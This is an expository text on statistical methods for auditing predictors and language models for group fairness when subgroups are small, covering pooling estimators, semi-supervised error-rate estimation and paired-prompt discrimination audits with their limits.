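Two teams have done this with American hospital records of people with diabetes, which Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) compiled for *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, imagine a hospital that offers extra care after discharge to the 20% of patients with the highest risk scores. They trained a logistic regression on a quarter of the records to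 predict readmission within 30 days. They used the other 73,988 admissions as the ground truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them.

Four racial categories, four age bands and two genders make 32 groups. A sample of 5,000 patients includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups have fewer than ten patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

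Herlihy and colleagues estimated six measures for every group. The selection rate is the share of patients the hospital refers to extra care, so comparing it between groups tests independence. The false negative rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the hospital did not refer. The other four are the share of referred patients who are readmitted, the false positive rate, the accuracy, and the AUC, which is the chance that a random readmitted patient scores higher than a random patient who was not readmitted.

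### Modelling the scores

All six measures depend on the same few things: how scores are distributed among a group's readmitted patients, how they are distributed among its other patients, and how many patients return. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, therefore model the scores themselves and calculate every measure from the result. A simple version of their model is

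R | A = a, X = x, Y = y ~ N(μ(a, x, y), σ²),

where X contains clinical variables such as the number of earlier hospital stays. The average μ adds up contributions from race, age, gender, outcome and the clinical variables. More elaborate versions add interactions between pairs of attributes, and some partially pool those interactions.

Suppose the model estimates that the scores of Hispanic women over 80 average 14 among readmitted patients and 12 among the rest, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases, and the hospital refers everyone who scores at least 15. If the scores are normally distributed, the false negative rate is 60 per cent, the false positive rate is 23 per cent and the AUC is 0.64. If 11 per cent of the group return to hospital, the selection rate is 0.11 × 40 + 0.89 × 23, or about 25 per cent. The sample includes only six of these women, too few to estimate these figures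 from their data alone.

The results depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the real scores have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, the share above the cut-off will be wrong however many patients the sample contains. Miller and colleagues recommend testing whether the model predicts unseen scores as well as a smoothed histogram of each group's own scores does. If the histogram does better, the auditor should revise the model or go back to the raw estimate. In a simulated heart-disease study where the scores contained interactions, a model without interactions gave worse AUC estimates than the raw ones, and this check detected its poor fit.

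Miller and colleagues also tested their method on the diabetes records, using a different predictor of whether patients ever returned for a diabetes-related problem. In samples of 5,000, their method was usually more accurate than raw estimates for small groups. Its intervals were less reliable. The table shows how often 95 per cent intervals contained the true value.

| Method | AUC | False positive rate | Share of positive predictions that are right |
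|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate with bootstrap | 95% | 58% | 53% |
| Score model: demographics only | 22% | 18% | 54% |
| Score model: clinical variables added | 87% | 53% | 72% |
| Score model: interactions added too | 89% | 52% | 71% |

The raw intervals also do badly in two of the three columns. Even the full range of the bootstrap results contained the actual false positive rate only 59 per cent of the time, probably because many groups had no false positives in the sample, so their bootstrap resamples had none either.

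### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues model the group rates directly, with a separate regression for each measure. Let mₐ be the raw rate in group a and σₐ its standard error. Their method chooses a constant c and coefficients β to minimise

Σ (c + β·xₐ − mₐ)²/σₐ² + λ Σ |βⱼ|.

The first sum makes the fitted rates match the raw ones, with more weight on groups whose rates are more precise. The second, called a lasso penalty, keeps the coefficients small and sets many of them to exactly zero. The list xₐ describes the group using ten indicators for the separate attribute values, such as "Hispanic" or "over 80", seven averages of clinical variables and outcomes, and 32 indicators that each pick out a single group.

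These last indicators let the method reproduce any set of rates. Every group gets its raw estimate when λ is zero, and all groups get the same weighted average when λ is very large. Cross-validation selects a value in between by fitting the regression to part of the sample and testing it on the rest. As the groups grow, the estimates can approach the true rates even if the attributes do not combine additively.

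The penalty is smaller when one coefficient explains a difference that many groups share. There are eight groups of patients over 80, one for each combination of race and gender. If all eight have a selection rate 5 percentage points above the other groups, a single coefficient of 0.05 for "over 80" can explain this and adds 0.05λ to the penalty. Eight separate group coefficients would add 0.40λ.

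A model with only the constant and the group indicators shows how the lasso treats a group that differs from the rest. If a group's raw rate is d above the constant, its coefficient β minimises (β − d)²/σₐ² + λ|β|, so β = d − λσₐ²/2, or zero if that is negative. The lasso therefore subtracts the same amount however large the deviation is, but subtracts more in small groups, where σₐ² is larger.

Empirical Bayes, as in the business school study, instead multiplies each deviation by a weight that depends on the group's size. The James–Stein estimator that Herlihy and colleagues tested multiplies every deviation by the same fraction,

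1 − (K − 3)σ² / Σ nₐ(mₐ − m̄)²,

or by zero if this is negative. Here K is the number of groups, m̄ is the overall average, and σ² is the variance for a single patient. The closer the observed differences are to what chance would produce, the smaller the fraction.

The next table compares the methods in an invented case where the average rate is 20 per cent. The James–Stein fraction is one half. Empirical Bayes uses a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between groups, and the lasso subtracts 2/n.

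| Patients in group | Raw | James–Stein | Empirical Bayes | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% | 29% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| 100 | 30% | 25% | 28% | 28% |

The lasso removes modest deviations in small groups but shrinks extreme ones less than empirical Bayes does. If a group of ten had a raw rate of 90 per cent, empirical Bayes would estimate 40 per cent and the lasso 70. The lasso is therefore less likely to obscure a group that really is exceptional, but more likely to give an extreme estimate for a group whose raw rate is due to chance.

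### Which estimates came closest

On the diabetes samples, James–Stein, empirical Bayes and structured regression were much more accurate than raw estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three performed similarly overall, though structured regression tended to do best in small groups and empirical Bayes did slightly better in large ones. Model-based metrics were clearly less accurate than all three.

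That last comparison somewhat disadvantages model-based metrics. Herlihy and colleagues gave that method the same descriptive variables as structured regression but not the 32 group indicators, so it could not represent a group that departs from the additive pattern. Still, the coverage figures from Miller and colleagues show that adding pairwise interactions does not eliminate the overconfidence.

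Model-based metrics also gave the narrowest confidence intervals, but these contained the true value much less often than they should. Structured regression gave intervals up to 20 per cent narrower than the raw ones while keeping coverage close to the stated level. A lasso estimate is biased by design, so adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give intervals that are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues instead use the lasso only to select variables, then fit a second regression that penalises only the variables the lasso rejected, and bootstrap the result.

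A 20 per cent reduction in standard error is useful but modest. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the reduction is equivalent to having about 56 per cent more patients, or three or four more in a group of six.

The raw intervals in this comparison were much better than those in Miller and colleagues' test because Herlihy and colleagues pooled the variance. They assumed that the variance for a single patient is the same in every group, estimated it from all the groups together, and divided it by each group's size. This gives a sensible interval even to a group whose raw rate is zero. An auditor who distrusts pooled rates can still use this method, since it pools only the variance. Calculating the variance separately for each group, or bootstrapping each group, produced intervals that missed the true value too often.

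Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to construct intervals for the James–Stein or empirical Bayes estimates. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model produces intervals automatically, but they are not always reliable. In simulated educational test results, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a hierarchical model's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 72 per cent of the time, even though the model had the same linear form as the simulation.

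Any method that pools also makes the groups' estimates depend on each other. The auditor therefore can't calculate the uncertainty of a gap between two groups by adding their squared standard errors, as with raw rates, and has to recalculate the gap in each bootstrap sample or posterior draw. Miller and colleagues leave the estimation of such gaps to further research.

Another option is to generate artificial patients. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the test data, produce many synthetic members of each small group, and measure the predictor's performance on them. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error of the performance estimate fell from 20.3 with the real test data alone to 11.9 with synthetic data. The method also gave better coverage than model-based metrics on five datasets, though these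 did not include the diabetes records. The synthetic patients contain no new information, but they help because the generator uses patterns from the whole dataset. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the generator may fail when there are only a handful of real cases.

### Why the false negative rate stays uncertain

Pooling worked well for the selection rate, which uses every patient, but the false negative rate uses only readmitted patients. If a tenth of patients return within 30 days, a sample of 5,000 contains about 500 readmitted patients, or 16 per group on average. A group of six patients will more often than not include no readmitted patients, which leaves its raw false negative rate undefined.

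Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a group of 250 patients with a selection rate of 20 per cent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 5 percentage points either way. If 25 of these patients are readmitted and the hospital failed to refer 70 per cent of them, the interval for the false negative rate extends 18 points either way.

Herlihy and colleagues used F-tests to check whether adding race, age and gender to the regression explained more of the variation between groups than chance would. It did for the selection rate, false positive rate and accuracy. For the false negative rate, chance alone would produce at least as good an improvement 47 per cent of the time. They conclude that the sample is too small to tell whether false negative rates differ between groups, not that the rates are equal. Structured regression can obscure this distinction because it pulls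 the groups' estimates towards a single rate when the data show no clear variation, so a chart without intervals would appear to show parity.

These F-tests also assume that the observations are independent. In a second dataset, Herlihy and colleagues tested five speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings, but only 105 people had made them. Treating every recording as independent suggested that race and gender interact in their effect on errors. Averaging each speaker's recordings first left clear effects of race and of gender, but no significant interaction. The number of people limits what an audit can find, and extra recordings of the same people add little.

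### Patients whose outcomes are unknown

Hospitals have scores for many patients whose outcomes they do not yet know, such as those they discharged last week. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses such "unlabelled" cases to estimate error rates. They show why labelled cases alone are often too few. Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of the data, 20 per cent of each group has the outcome, and the predictor detects 95 per cent of those cases in one group and 90 per cent in the other. Estimating this 5-point gap to within 1 point takes at least 96,000 labelled cases.

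If the scores are accurate probabilities, the auditor can estimate a group's false negative rate without knowing the outcomes. Suppose a group has 1,000 unlabelled patients. The 800 below the cut-off have an average risk of 8 per cent, so about 64 of them will return. The 200 above it have an average risk of 25 per cent, so about 50 will return. The expected false negative rate is 64/114, or 56 per cent.

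Scores are often not accurate probabilities, so Ji and colleagues first use the labelled cases to correct them. In each group g, the corrected log-odds for a score s are

c_g + a_g log s − b_g log(1 − s).

Each group has its own three parameters, a_g, b_g and c_g, which the model partially pools across groups. If a_g and b_g are 1 and c_g is 0, the score does not change. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, in estimating the gap between two groups for a neural network's predictions. The middle method uses a Bayesian prior but no unlabelled cases.

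| Data and attribute | Gap in | Labelled cases | Raw | Bayesian, labelled only | With unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | Accuracy | 10 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Bank marketing, age | Accuracy | 10 | 15.9 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| Adult, gender | True positive rate | 200 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| COMPAS, gender | True positive rate | 200 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| German credit, gender | True positive rate | 200 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

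The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, so these are large improvements on the kind of measure where the other methods failed. The German data are an exception because 200 labels nearly determine the answer in a test set of only 334 people.

The method requires labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population, and the three-parameter curve to describe how scores relate to outcomes in each group. With only ten labelled cases, the estimates depend heavily on the priors, which are centred on the scores being accurate. The auditor is then mostly assuming that the scores give the correct risks for each group, although an audit should detect a score that overstates one group's risk.

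More labels do not necessarily fix this. Ji and colleagues found that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, simulated a case in which the scores' relation to the outcome also depended on the group and on another variable. The method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true gap about 70 per cent of the time with 400 labelled cases, but less than 40 per cent of the time with 1,000. A constant bias of about 1.4 standard errors at the smaller sample size would produce both figures, because extra labels narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true gap.

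Gao and Gronsbell replace the fixed curve with a flexible regression in each group, which predicts the outcome from the score, the yes-or-no decision and any other useful variables. Because the regression includes the decision, its predicted outcomes in the labelled sample add up to almost exactly the right total, both for referred patients and for the others. The estimated error rates therefore approach the true ones as the labelled sample grows, even if the regression has the wrong shape.

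They tested this method on a model that detects depression from hospital discharge notes, using 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. The method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5 per cent compared with using the labelled patients alone, but the gaps were still not significant. The patients to be labelled must be chosen at random, and each group needs a reasonable number of them. Coverage fell in simulations where the smallest group had about 40 labelled cases, so the method is of little use for a group of six.

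### When pooling adds little

Pooling does not always help as much as it did with the diabetes data. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), empirical Bayes had a lower average squared error than raw estimates even with 50 observations per group, but its advantage shrank as the groups grew. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), Kawano, Li and Parker estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. Pulling every task's estimate towards a common average barely improved on the raw estimates, which had an error of 8.2 percentage points.

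If the true accuracies of the tasks in Kawano and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 25 points, the pooling weight on each task's own data would already be 0.9, and even ideal pooling would reduce the error only to 7.8 points. Most of the improvement came from information about the tasks, especially the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Kawano and colleagues reduced the error to 5.9 points by using this share both to adjust the raw estimates and to predict each task's accuracy, and by pooling related tasks more strongly. The clinical averages in structured regression serve the same purpose.

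An auditor without the full data cannot look up which estimator came closest. Kawano and colleagues instead divide the sample into parts, fit each estimator on all but one part, and compare its estimates with the raw rates in the part left out. Noise in those raw rates makes every estimator look worse than it is, so the researchers estimate the effect of the noise and remove it, much as Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups. In repeated samples of user ratings, this method chose estimators about as well as fitting and testing on two separate samples with the same total number of labels. It was also the only procedure tested that gave a realistic error for the estimator it chose.

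### When a gap reflects the mix of patients

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a gap between groups, even one estimated precisely, may appear when the predictor is the best possible for every group. This is another example of infra-marginality, because groups that differ in their mix of risks usually differ in their error rates too.

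In the following invented example, 30 per cent of patients with frequent earlier stays return to hospital, compared with 10 per cent of other patients. Among those who return, the hospital had referred 80 per cent of the patients with frequent earlier stays and 10 per cent of the others, regardless of group.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent earlier stays | 500 | 100 |
| Other patients | 500 | 900 |
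| Readmitted | 150 + 50 = 200 | 30 + 90 = 120 |
| Readmitted but not referred | 30 + 45 = 75 | 6 + 81 = 87 |
| False negative rate | 38% | 73% |

Pfohl and colleagues propose reporting a controlled comparison alongside the ordinary one. The auditor weights each patient by the chance that someone with the same characteristics belongs to the group in question. For the Blues, the weight is 100/600 for frequent patients and 900/1,400 for the others. The weighted population has the Blues' mix of patients and a false negative rate of 73 per cent. The Blues' own rate is the same, so the mix accounts for the whole gap.

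Which characteristics to control for depends on how the groups differ. Controlling for the predictor's inputs removes the gap if the same inputs imply the same risk in every group and the predictor does not use group membership. If a disease is more common in some groups but produces the same symptoms in all of them, the auditor should control for the outcome. Controlling for the score tests sufficiency. In American census data, differences in inputs explained more of the racial gaps in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding race to the model improved the predictions for nearly every group.

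A controlled comparison can also make a bad predictor look fair. Suppose a predictor ignores group membership and gives uselessly inaccurate scores to patients with frequent earlier stays. It does this in every group, so the gap disappears after controlling for earlier stays. Choosing what to control for raises the same question as choosing the permitted variables at Berkeley. If the Blues have fewer earlier stays because they cannot afford hospital care, the mix of patients explains the gap but does not justify it.

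Herlihy and colleagues found that race, age and gender still helped to explain selection rates in the diabetes data after they accounted for each group's clinical and outcome averages. However, those averages are a crude summary of patients' health. Readmission is also an imperfect measure of who needs extra care, since patients who struggle to get back into hospital will look as if they didn't need it.

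The records may also leave out some patients. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a patient's inclusion depends on both group and outcome, even a predictor that is ideal for the recorded patients can be wrong about the rest, and this error cannot be detected from the records alone. More data of the same kind does not help. Kawano and colleagues drew samples of chatbot ratings in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. As the samples grew, the bias in estimated satisfaction remained, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value far less often than they should.

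## Language models tested on written applicants

An auditor testing a language model can make up as many applicants from each group as the budget allows. The auditor writes a prompt that describes an applicant and asks for a yes or no, then sends it again with only the race, sex or age changed. With real data, such as a sample of hospital records, an auditor may find only six Hispanic women over 80 and have no way to get more.

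The method comes from labour economics. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

### What a paired prompt tests

Let x be everything in the prompt except the protected attribute, and let D(x, a) be the probability that the model answers yes when the attribute is a. A paired-prompt audit checks whether D(x, a) = D(x, b) for the same x. This is conditional parity with x as the permitted variable. Two real applicants hardly ever have the same x, but the auditor writes a version of each prompt for every group, so every group is represented at each x tested.

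The audit measures only D, so it cannot test independence. A group's overall approval rate also depends on how common each kind of application is among its members, just as overall admission rates at Berkeley depended on which departments people applied to. The audit cannot test separation either, because that requires knowing who would repay, and invented applicants have no repayment outcomes.

A fourth criterion sounds like the paired test but can give the opposite verdict. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a score counterfactually fair if a person would have had the same distribution of scores in a world where they belonged to another group:

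P(R_(A←b) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R_(A←a) = r | X = x, A = a), for every r and b.

X is the information the predictor has about the person, and R_(A←b) is the score they would have had with the attribute set to b. To calculate it, the analyst infers the person's background traits from x and a, changes the attribute to b, and then recalculates everything the attribute influences, including x.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. One racial group also prefers red cars but is no more aggressive than anyone else. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that a car's redness, in points, equals the driver's aggressiveness plus 2 if the driver is Green. One insurer charges $100 per point of redness. Another first subtracts 2 points for Greens. Take a Green with an aggressiveness of 4, whose car has 6 points:

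| Test | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Same car, driver relabelled as Blue | $600 and $600: passes | $400 and $600: fails |
| Same aggressiveness, driver had been Blue | $600 and $400: fails | $400 and $400: passes |
| Independence among real drivers | Fails | Passes |
| Separation among real drivers | Fails | Passes |

The car stays the same in the paired prompt but can change under counterfactual fairness, because a Blue driver with the same temperament would have bought one with 4 points. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model like this one, an ordinary regression on both car and race gives the second insurer's prices.

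Counterfactual fairness doesn't always agree with separation. If prejudiced employers make it harder for one group to keep a job and so to repay loans, a perfect predictor of repayment satisfies separation but is not counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model of how race affects the other variables, and people can dispute that model even when they agree on the data. Much of the appeal of a paired prompt is that it doesn't need such a model, but it can't detect the first insurer's proxy.

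### Anthropic's seventy decisions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, audited Claude 2.0, made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to suggest decisions that people might delegate to such a model, and to write a template for each. They kept the 70 of 96 where a yes was clearly good for the person. The decisions ranged from mortgages, parole and organ transplants to whether to go on a date.

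Each template appeared with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 135 versions of each decision and 9,450 prompts in total. A second set of prompts used a name such as Jalen Washington in place of the explicit race and gender. The recorded result for each prompt was the probability the model gave to "yes".

They analysed these probabilities with a mixed-effects model, a type of hierarchical model. For scenario s and an applicant with attributes x₁, x₂ and so on, it can be written as

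log-odds of yes = β₀ + u₀ₛ + Σ (βₖ + uₖₛ)xₖ + error.

The coefficient βₖ, which Tamkin and colleagues call the discrimination score, is the average effect of an attribute, such as being Black, relative to a baseline of a white man of 60. A score of 1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of a yes to 73 per cent. The term u₀ₛ accounts for the model approving more people in some scenarios than in others. The terms uₖₛ allow an attribute to matter more for a visa than for a loan, for example, and the analysis partially pools them across scenarios.

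Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and disfavoured people older than 60. When names replaced explicit labels, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black applicants was no longer significant. The pattern was similar across most scenarios and when the prompts were rewritten as bullet points, in emotional language or with typing errors.

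Every combination appears in every scenario, so no group is small. Simple averages therefore gave nearly the same estimates and error bars as the mixed-effects model, and pooling mattered much less here than in the hospital data. The analysis adds the effects of race and gender without interactions, so it could not show whether Black women are treated differently from what the two effects would predict, although the data include as many Black women as white men.

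Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographics, reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15, and the answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. In a later study, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) rewrote 65 of the scenarios so that the versions differed only in race, gender and the necessary grammar, and added a version that mentioned neither race nor gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its answers to that blind version by 3.85 in log-odds on average, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 98 per cent. Telling it to ignore race and gender narrowed the gaps between groups but increased this difference to 4.64. A model can therefore treat groups equally on average while its individual decisions depend heavily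 on the information it was told to ignore.

One remedy is to let the model send a fresh copy of itself a prompt with the applicant's race removed. The copy's answer then can't depend directly on race, though it can still depend on details correlated with race, such as a red car.

### Why more prompts are not more evidence

The number of scenarios and names limits the effective sample size in these audits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people makes intervals too narrow.

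Suppose an auditor sends n prompts for each sex in each of S scenarios. Differences in how generous the scenarios are cancel out, because both sexes face the same ones. But the gap between the sexes may itself vary between scenarios, with standard deviation τ. If the model says yes about half the time, the squared standard error of the average gap is

τ²/S + 0.5/(Sn).

More prompts per scenario shrink only the second term. An analysis that treats all prompts as independent leaves out the first. With τ at 10 percentage points:

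| Scenarios | Prompts per sex in each | Standard error, prompts treated as independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 50 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

Sending ten times as many prompts barely helps, while spreading the original number over ten times as many scenarios more than halves the error.

The same thing happens when evaluators measure a model's average behaviour rather than a gap. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users and collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Because responses to the same prompt resembled each other, the 8,830 held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, and the paper reports that its intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

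In tests of programming ability, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that pooling all runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about the problems in the test. Similarly, an auditor who repeats the one prompt a particular employer uses can learn a lot about the model's behavior on that prompt, but not much about whether the model discriminates in hiring generally.

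Names add a similar error. If each group has K names, and the model's treatment of names within a group varies with a standard deviation of ν, the names add 2ν²/K to the squared standard error. With two names per group and ν at 3 points, the standard error is at least 3 points, however many prompts the auditor sends. With one name per group, the auditor can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name.

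Using more names doesn't remove every problem, because a name suggests several things at once. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a mixed-effects analysis to separate some of them and found that all the models it tested tended to favour names that were more popular and more associated with women, older people and white people. If the Black names in an audit are also rarer, part of the apparent racial gap may be a preference for common names.

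### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built HiBayES, a general framework and software package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results like these (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Repeated answers are grouped by question and questions by subject, and several language models may answer the same questions. HiBayES models the variation at each level separately and partially pools the estimates, so it can handle subjects with fewer than 20 results.

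One of its examples uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, which each model attempted about ten times. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved. If that were true of every task, ten attempts at a task would give no more information than one. A plain binomial model assumes that tasks of the same kind share a success rate. Luettgau and colleagues instead use a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate rate for each task from a shared distribution. This model fitted the results better.

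HiBayES was not designed for discrimination audits, but an auditor could adapt it. For Black and white applicants, with n answers for each combination of scenario s and name m, the model might be

yes answers ~ Binomial(n, p),

log-odds of p = cₛ + vₘ + (β + uₛ) × Black,

uₛ ~ N(0, τ²), vₘ ~ N(0, ν²).

"Black" is 1 for a Black-sounding name and 0 for a white-sounding one, and β is the average racial gap. The model also estimates τ and ν, so the interval for β widens when the gap varies between scenarios or when names within a group get different treatment.

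Luettgau and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast with ordinary methods. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. They point out that the raw standard errors are much narrower than their statistical model's 95 per cent intervals, but a 95 per cent interval is wider by definition, extending about two standard errors either way. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 44 to 50 per cent for coding, almost the same as their model's 44 to 49. Each question appeared only once in that example, so neither method had to correct for repetition.

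Two of their choices would also be risky in an audit. They treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies within the other's, but a very wide interval contains almost any other, so a group with little data would often pass. Under their prior, subjects typically differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, but coding and reasoning differ by 1.8. Thousands of questions can override such a prior, but with a handful of scenarios, using the same prior on τ would largely amount to assuming that the gap does not vary, and the interval would again be too narrow.

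Later work supports the general approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. NIST, the American standards agency, found that well-specified mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently.

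### What recent audits found

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, four pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings, and asked whether to call the applicant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured white applicants, as the employers in Boston and Chicago had. It recommended calling applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

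Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations, probably due to changes in training. The later results are fairly consistent across companies, but a single model represents the earlier generation. The intervals also allow for variation between job postings but not between names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, modelled both kinds of variation. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field they combined 12 profiles with 40 names, using five names for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage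 points less often than those with white names, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 more. The choice of name within a group made almost no difference, and leaving out any one name or profile changed the results little.

The audit used 12 profiles per field, so it could miss some disparities. For hiring, the data rule out a ratings advantage for Black applicants of more than about 0.08 points on the five-point scale, but the limits on ranking gaps in lending and triage are much looser. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which is at least as large as any demographic difference the audit measured in the rankings.

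Vohra and Ravikiran also describe how a paired audit can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions for a smaller set of prompts, one version seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 rating points behind. But the schedule that matched names to profiles had given the Black names weaker applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the new wording changed the gap by about 0.01 points.

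Some recent systems show small gender effects. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) reran Anthropic's 70 scenarios on six "decision models", language models built to return a probability for each option so that software can act on the top answer. Havinga averaged the gap between women and men within each scenario before calculating intervals. Five of the six models favoured women, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, or at most 1.5 percentage points. Changing a man to a woman altered the top answer in 1 to 3.5 per cent of pairs. One model, Jev, also changed 1.4 per cent of its answers when Havinga repeated the requests, so any single changed answer from it may be noise.

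The direction can depend on the task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models, most of them older, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. They used at least 670 full names per group, so no single name could affect the results much. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. But the versions also described men and women differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A test on 300 résumés separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

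An audit with few scenarios can fail to rule out large differences between groups. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) first gave four models six cases of acute pain, with two names per group. They found no significant differences but could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. They then tested 17 models in 24 configurations, adding 50 cases written by clinicians. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and all differences in rated pain were within one point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of answers from one configuration and 93 per cent from another.

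### What written applicants leave out

The average gap in an audit depends on which cases the auditor writes. Suppose a model favours men by 10 percentage points among borderline applicants and treats everyone else equally. If 60 per cent of the written cases are borderline, the audit will report a gap of 6 points. If only 10 per cent of an employer's male applicants and 10 per cent of its female applicants are borderline, the gap there will be 1 point. A hierarchical model cannot correct for this, because it generalises only to scenarios like those in the test.

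Written cases also have to signal the applicant's group, and models may not infer the intended one. Keita and colleagues had four models identify the race in complete profiles. The models named the intended group at least 98.5 per cent of the time for Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions, but only 8 per cent of the time for white versions, for which they mostly answered that the race was unclear. A comparison of "Black" with "white" applicants may therefore compare a group whose race the models recognise with one whose race they usually don't.

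The largest omission in these tests is how features are distributed among real applicants. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career break and approves everyone else. It passes every paired prompt, because changing the applicant's sex never changes the answer. If 30 per cent of the women who apply and 10 per cent of the men have had a career break, the model approves 70 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. Writing more applicants would not reveal this, because the share of women with career breaks has to be measured among real applicants. The descriptions in Keita and colleagues' résumés raise the same issue. If real references call men decisive more often than women, a model that sets higher pay for applicants described that way will pay men more, even if it ignores names.
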